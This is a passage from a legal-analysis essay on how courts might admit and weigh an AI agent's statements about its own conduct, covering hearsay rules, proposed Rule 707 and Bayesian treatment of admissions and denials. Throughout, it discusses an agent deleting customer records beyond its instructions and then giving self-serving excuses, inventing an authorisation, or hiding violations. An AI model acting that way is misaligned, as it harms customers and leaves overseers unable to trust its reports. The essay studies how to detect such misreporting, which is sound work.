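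Many hearsay exceptions exist because courts sometimes need the words of people nobody can question, including people who have died. These exceptions let a judge admit a statement when the circumstances in which someone made it give a reason to trust it. They weaken the federal committee's reason for setting hearsay law aside, which was that the law's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

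Bellin's proposal is clearly better than Rule 707 for self-reports because it applies whether or not a statement resembles expert testimony, so it would cover the agent's excuse from the start. The existing federal exceptions would then apply to the agent's statements roughly as follows.

| Exception | What it requires of a person's statement | Likely result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state of mind | It describes a current motive or plan, not a memory | "The ticket covers these accounts, so I will delete them", written before the deletion, could come in. An explanation written afterwards could not. |
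| Business records | Someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, as a regular practice, and nothing suggests it is untrustworthy | A routine report at the end of the job might come in. An answer to an engineer investigating a complaint probably would not. |
| Excited utterance | The person was under the stress of a startling event | A claim of panic, like the Replit agent's, should stay out, because nothing shows that the agent was under stress. |
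| Statement against interest | The speaker is unavailable, and a reasonable person would have said it only if it were true, because it was so damaging to them | A confession should stay out, because it costs the model nothing. |
| Residual exception | Strong grounds for trusting it, including any supporting evidence, and nothing better is reasonably available | An explanation that reruns support might come in, but the reruns may be better evidence. |

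These results are mostly sensible. Under the exception for a present state of mind, a court would favour what the agent wrote before acting over what it wrote when someone asked for an excuse, as a good investigator would. But the exception is based on the assumption that people know their current intentions, and a model's written reasoning can omit what really influenced it or include an invented authorisation. Earlier reasoning that a judge admits under this exception could still mislead the jury.

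Bellin's approach would also make it harder for the customer to use the agent's admission as evidence. If the admission became hearsay, the customer would need the rule on an opponent's own statements, which probably does not cover software agents. A company could then object to the admissions of its AI system but not to those of its staff. I would support the proposal only if the drafters added software to that rule, which would take one sentence.

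The hearsay exceptions fit AI findings less well. None is specifically for the results of a well-tested program. When prosecutors use such a program to prepare a case, its report may not count as an ordinary business record either. They could still call an expert who relied on the program, since experts may base opinions on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would. Otherwise they would need the residual exception, and the judge would again have to decide whether the program was reliable. For findings, then, the redraft of Rule 707 gives judges more specific guidance.

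Changing the definition of hearsay would not give criminal defendants a constitutional right to confront an AI system. Courts could still hold that a machine is not a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, even if the rules of evidence classified its output as hearsay.

### Access, testing and impeachment

Roth's proposals go beyond rules about what a jury may hear. In her 2017 article, she argued that different machines need different safeguards, and that many of these should apply before trial. The opposing side should get access to the machine and be able to test it with other inputs and assumptions. They should also be able to obtain the machine's earlier outputs, much as a lawyer can obtain a witness's earlier statements, and use any inconsistencies to attack its credibility. Roth also discussed warning juries and, for some machines, requiring supporting evidence.

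Several of these ideas appear in the May 2026 redraft. Its note tells judges to consider whether outsiders can get a research licence to test the system. It also suggests that a party could challenge AI output by pointing out earlier inconsistencies, as the rules already allow when the jury hears an absent person's statements. Roth also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because a party may not know before trial that it will need an expert.

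Access would help the customer more than any other reform discussed here. The customer's expert could rerun the agent without the ticket and ask it 50 times, in neutral words, for an explanation. If the agent blamed the ticket in 20 answers, a faulty script in 18 and a user's request in 12, the customer could show the jury that the company had picked the answer that suited it. The same tools would work on a finding, such as a DNA match, so nobody would first need to settle what kind of statement the AI system had made.

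A right of access would be difficult to use in practice. A company that rents its agent from a developer may not be able to hand over the model, and the developer may have retired that version by the time of the trial. The right would therefore need a duty to preserve the model, or at least to keep it available under secure conditions, once a lawsuit is likely. It would also do little for a customer who cannot pay for the tests, so access should accompany an admissibility rule such as Rule 707 or Bellin's, under which the party offering the statement has to justify it first.

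### Ontario's draft rules and the American states

Ontario's draft rules apply to civil cases and rely more on disclosure. Wilbur reports that if a party acknowledges that an AI system produced all or part of a piece of evidence, a judge could require the party to identify the system, its training data, and its inputs and prompts. The judge could also ask for evidence that the system is valid and reliable. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible for the rules, said the committee had consulted lawyers and then sent a "seriously amended" set to the province's attorney general.

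The committee's main worry about disclosure was prompts. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, which would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. But prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and legal privilege may protect them, so the draft gives the other side no automatic right to see them. A party does not have to disclose its prompts, but Lauwers warns that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence".

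This compromise would work well for the agent's explanation. Asking the agent "Why were these records deleted?" could produce a very different account from telling it to "Confirm that the ticket authorised this", and a company that refused to disclose its engineer's prompt would risk losing the evidence. The draft seems to apply whether or not the output resembles expert testimony, so it should cover self-reports without the argument that Rule 707 invites.

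The draft's two priorities on bias fit self-reports less well. They are unrepresentative samples and the kind of discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits, which are serious risks when an AI system assesses workers or job applicants. An agent explaining its own mistake is more likely to be biased in its own favour, so the judge should ask for test results on self-reports specifically.

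The draft presumes that undisclosed AI-generated material is inadmissible. The presumption is aimed mainly at fabricated video and audio, but it might also cover an AI agent's explanation that a company presented as a manager's own account.

American states have not agreed on an approach, according to Bellin, and much of their work has concerned forgeries. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence* says that expert groups in New York, California and Texas each suggested that courts take the lead for now. Louisiana passed a law, Act 250 of 2025, that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The law would not stop a company from offering a genuine transcript in which its AI agent says something false. Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the delay in federal rulemaking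 affects them too.

### Managing with the present rules

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. She added that judges who encountered such evidence could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant because the existing rules on experts cover sophisticated computer analysis.

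Owens disagreed on the facts, saying that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association made the same point in their comments, especially about criminal cases. The Justice Department's lawyers are usually on the other side of those cases and may have less reason to notice the problem.

Under Rule 611, a careful judge can fill the gap, but nothing obliges a judge to do so. One defendant might get a full hearing on a facial recognition match while another in the same courthouse only hears an officer read the match out. This is a good reason to adopt a rule for findings, even if few cases have arisen. The second version of Rule 707 would be a reasonable choice. For self-reports, I prefer Bellin's definition, with the change that lets customers use a company's own software against it, along with a right to rerun the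 agent.

Until a rule like this is in force, the customer's lawyer has to ask for protection in each case. Before trial, the lawyer can ask the judge to order the company to hand over the transcript, the prompts and the agent's other explanations of the deletion, and to keep the same version of the agent available for testing. If the company cannot or will not, the lawyer has a much stronger argument for excluding the agent's excuse under Rule 403.

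## Deciding how much weight a statement deserves

If a judge lets the jury hear the agent's explanation, the jurors still have to decide how much to believe it. The engineer has faced the same decision since the day of the deletion. The jurors and the engineer all need to know how often the agent gives such an explanation when it is true, and how often when it is false.

### What an admission or a denial is worth

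If the engineer asks the agent whether the deletion broke its instructions, a yes is an admission, and a reply that a ticket authorised the deletion is a denial.

Suppose, for illustration, that this version of the agent deleted records in 1,000 migrations, that 20% of them involved a violation, and that the agent admits 74% of its violations and wrongly admits a violation in 5% of clean runs. The 74% is plausible for a model trained to confess, since OpenAI's model admitted at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 tests.

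| | Agent admits | Agent denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 148 | 52 | 200 |
| Clean run | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Of the agent's 188 admissions, 148 are true, so an admission raises the probability of a violation from 20% to about 79%. Of its 812 denials, 52 are false, so a denial lowers the probability to about 6%.

This calculation is Bayes' rule, which is quicker to apply using odds. Before the agent answers, the odds of a violation are 1 to 4, or 0.25. An admission is 14.8 times as probable after a violation as after a clean run (74% divided by 5%), a number called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying 0.25 by 14.8 gives odds of 3.7 to 1, which is 79% again. For a denial, the ratio is 26% divided by 95%, or about 0.27, so the odds fall to about 0.07 to 1.

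The chance that the agent admits a violation (74%) is easy to confuse with the chance that an admission is true (79%). The two figures are close here only by coincidence. If violations happened in 2% of runs instead of 20%, the agent would still admit 74% of them, but only 23% of its admissions would be true.

The starting probability therefore matters a great deal, and it should come from runs like the one under investigation, because a migration that led a customer to sue is not typical. If half of such runs involved a violation, a denial would still leave a probability of about 21%. Forensic experts handle this by reporting only the likelihood ratio and leaving the starting probability to the court. *From understanding to justifying* explains that DNA experts already get such ratios from software.

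The calculation changes again if the agent is trying to hide what it did. The next table keeps the 20% starting figure and the 5% rate of false admissions, and varies only how often the agent admits a real violation.

| Share of violations admitted | Probability of a violation after an admission | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 79% | 6% |
| 40% | 67% | 14% |
| 10% | 33% | 19% |

In the last row, a denial lowers the probability from 20% to 19%, so the engineer learns almost nothing from it. The denial might be worded exactly like one from the more honest agent, and the engineer can tell them apart only by using the test record.

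Other evidence can change the odds again. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the ticket only after the engineer's question, and that in test migrations this happened in 30% of violations and 3% of clean runs. That ratio of 10 would raise the probability of a violation from the 6% left after the denial to about 41%. This multiplication is valid only if opening the ticket late and denying a violation are unrelated once we know whether there was a violation. They may well be related, because an agent that is about to deny a violation has a reason to look for an excuse. It is safer to count how often the two occurred together in the tests.

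### Why error rates from tests may not carry over

The 74% and 5% would have to come from test migrations, but a lawsuit would concern a real migration, which may have differed in ways that matter. An average over ordinary prompts would have been badly wrong for the blogger's trained model, which hid nearly all its failures when prompted to claim full compliance.

Smaller changes to a prompt also affect the confidence a model reports. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' confidence in fixed answers to trivia questions changed across equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. That would rarely reverse a judgement, but it makes a threshold such as "accept anything above 80%" unreliable.

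A change of settings can reverse the relationship between the probability a model gives an answer and whether that answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched on and off. Answers to which the model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A company that validated its agent in one mode and deployed it in the other could therefore put more trust in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

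Detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kind of data used in training, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets (guessing would give 0.5).

Roth describes another limit on testing in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024). Studies can show how often DNA software wrongly links a person to a sample, but they cannot directly check whether a reported likelihood ratio is ten times too high, because there is no true value to compare it with. The ratio for an AI agent's admission is easier to check because testers calculate it by counting answers in runs where they knew what had happened.

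The number of test runs has to be large enough. If a company ran 20 clean migrations and saw no false admissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, an admission would raise the probability of a violation to 57% rather than 79%. Anyone relying on test figures should repeat the calculation with the least favourable rates consistent with the tests and see whether the decision changes.

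### Ten copies are not ten witnesses

Asking ten copies of the agent the same question takes little effort. If their answers were independent, each denial would multiply the odds of a violation by 0.27, and ten denials would cut the probability from 20% to less than one in a million.

But suppose a badly worded ticket misleads every copy in 40 of the 200 runs with violations. All ten copies then deny a violation in those 40 runs, and also in the 760 clean runs where a single copy would deny one. Of the 800 runs with ten denials, 40, or 5%, are violations. This share is about one percentage point lower than it would be after a single denial, despite the nine extra copies.

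A language model can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models the American law school admission test five times and found that the best ones typically made the same few errors every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students had asked models difficult science questions, repeating each one 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those.

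GPT-4.1 is an old model that does not reason before it answers, but reasoning does not remove the problem. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical, and the rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but it makes comparing answers from copies of a model less useful for catching the errors that remain.

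Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the items were ones on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible. The panel still did no better than its best member. If ten copies of one agent had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the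 same formula would make them worth 1.2 votes.

Choosing a checker from another developer is not a reliable remedy either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues explain that a less similar checker can be worse because the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim depends on each one's error rate as well as on the correlation between them. Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3, will both accept 3.7% of them. Replacing one with a checker that is less similar (a correlation of 0.2) but accepts 20% of false claims raises the figure to 4.4%. In their experiments with 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but made almost no consistent difference to how many false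 claims got past both.

Another proposed check works even when nobody knows the truth. An engineer could ask one fresh copy of the model whether the ticket covered the deleted accounts, and ask another whether it did not. If both say yes, one of them is wrong. But a model that consistently misreads the ticket will still pass, so a second kind of evidence, such as the database log, is worth more than any number of further answers.

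### When an admission counts for more than a denial

Courts trust a person's damaging admission because the person could lose their job or liberty by making it. An AI agent loses nothing by admitting a violation, so its admission deserves extra weight only if it rarely admits to violations that did not happen. How often it does so depends on how its developer trained it.

Suppose a developer rewarded the agent for admitting faults, whether or not they were real. If the agent then admitted a violation in 60% of the runs without one, an admission would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to only 24%. OpenAI's method rewards accuracy instead, but in the hallucination tests its model still confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had made nothing up. With a false-admission rate of 20%, the admission in the deleted-records case would raise the probability to 48% instead of 79%.

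Questioning, like training, can make a statement uninformative. If leading questions like those put to Claude Opus 4.7 would make a model concede a point whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the concession deserves no weight.

A denial can also be stronger evidence than an admission. If an agent admits 99% of its violations, its denial of a suspected violation would lower the probability that it committed that violation to about 0.3%.

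Unlike its agent, the company has something to lose, and its standing instructions may tell the agent to protect its reputation. If the agent admits a violation despite those instructions, the admission is more convincing provided that the instructions suppress false admissions by a larger proportion than true ones. Suppose they cut true admissions to 10% and false ones to 0.5%. An admission would then raise the probability of a violation to 83%. If false admissions stayed at 5%, the probability would reach only 33%. Running the tests again with the company's instructions in place would show how much they suppress each kind of admission.

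### How people judge machine statements

Jurors will not usually do these calculations, and experiments suggest that people are poor at judging from an AI system's words whether it is right. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), 301 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Given a right answer and a wrong one, participants who saw the standard explanations would rate the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence scores would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

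Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants also responded to phrases such as "I am not sure", and their judgements improved when those phrases matched the model's internal confidence. The models tested are now out of date, but there is no obvious reason to think that long answers sway readers less today.

People do not always defer to machines, though. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from what participants believed was an AI lie detector. Participants resisted its findings of lying much more than its findings of truth, and they resisted findings of lying more when the detector's confidence was higher. Part of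 that increase comes from the scale, since an extreme score leaves more room to disagree, but their disagreement with findings of truth did not grow in the same way. When the detector was right 89% of the time, it ranked a true account above a false one about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants who could see its verdicts.

Studies closer to a jury trial give a mixed picture:

- **A bullet-matching algorithm.** Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, found that people gave the evidence high ratings for reliability and credibility in every version of the case. With nearly all the ratings at the top of the scale, the study could not show much about what difference the algorithm made.
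- **Familiar and unfamiliar methods.** In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, a survey of 897 mock jurors, the odds of a guilty decision were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with a new voice-comparison technique.
- **Advice on sentencing.** *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* gave participants conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI system. According to *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a later reanalysis, mitigating circumstances changed the sentences but the source of the advice made no significant difference.

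Defence lawyers describe more deference than the experiments showed. Public defenders interviewed for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) felt that judges and jurors often treated forensic software as objective and therefore reliable. One defender summed up the attitude as "A machine doesn't have feelings." Their accounts come from real trials, unlike the experimental results, but defenders are also more likely to remember the cases in which software hurt their clients.

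An AI statement can also distort what people remember of other evidence. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Some people received a report with errors, which impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it. Watching body-camera footage or actively looking for errors in the report largely prevented both effects.

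That result supports showing jurors the original log before they hear the agent's account of it. A judge who warns jurors about the agent's reliability could also give them the counts from the test migrations. A statement such as "40 of its 188 admissions were false" is easier to use than a likelihood ratio and harder to ignore than a general warning.

### What different decisions require

A safety reviewer can decide whether to keep looking without deciding whether the agent's denial is true. If another set of reruns costs $500 and a missed violation would cost the company $100,000, looking further is worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation is above 0.5%, assuming the reruns would find it. The 6% probability that remains after an honest agent's denial is far above that. The reviewer can also act on an admission that may well be false, for example by suspending the agent's permission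 to delete records until she knows more.

In most American civil cases, the customer has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. On the arithmetic alone, an admission that brings the probability to 79% would be enough, while one that brings it to 48% would not. The two figures differ only because they assume different rates of false admissions, so lawyers on both sides should expect to spend much of their time on that rate. A real jury would also consider the ticket, the logs and the witnesses.

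A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on this, but 79% is too low, since about one admission in five would be false. Raising the probability from 20% to even 95% would require a likelihood ratio of 76. An agent that admits 74% of violations would reach that ratio only if it made false admissions in no more than about 1% of clean runs. Showing that with reasonable confidence would take about 300 clean test runs with no false admissions.

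Even then, the agent's admission would show only that the agent broke its instructions. If prosecutors accused an employee of using the ticket to destroy records, they would still have to prove what the employee did and intended. The 20% starting figure comes from other migrations, so it is not evidence about that employee. Roth notes that scholars have objected since the 1970s to verdicts based on statistics alone.

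American law requires supporting evidence for some confessions and for the testimony of accomplices. Roth mentions a proposal that one machine's opinion should not be enough for a conviction unless a second expert system supports it. The research on shared errors suggests this would be weak protection if both systems were language models. A better rule would require support from something other than an AI system's judgement, such as a record the system could not have altered.

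The demands below apply to any of these decisions, though a reviewer can begin work before all of them are met.

| Kind of statement | What to demand before relying on it | When to give it little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about the world | Error rates from cases like this one; the inputs, settings and version; every earlier result on the same material; a chance to rerun the system with different assumptions | The only support is that other AI systems agree |
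| Record of events | A complete copy from a system the agent could not alter; a comparison with a second record; a clear separation between software entries and text the model wrote | The agent could edit it, or there are unexplained gaps |
| Self-report | The full prompt and transcript; rates of true and false admissions for the same version under similar pressure; what its training rewarded; reruns with the claimed reason removed | The question was leading, or nobody has tested the model when it had a reason to mislead |
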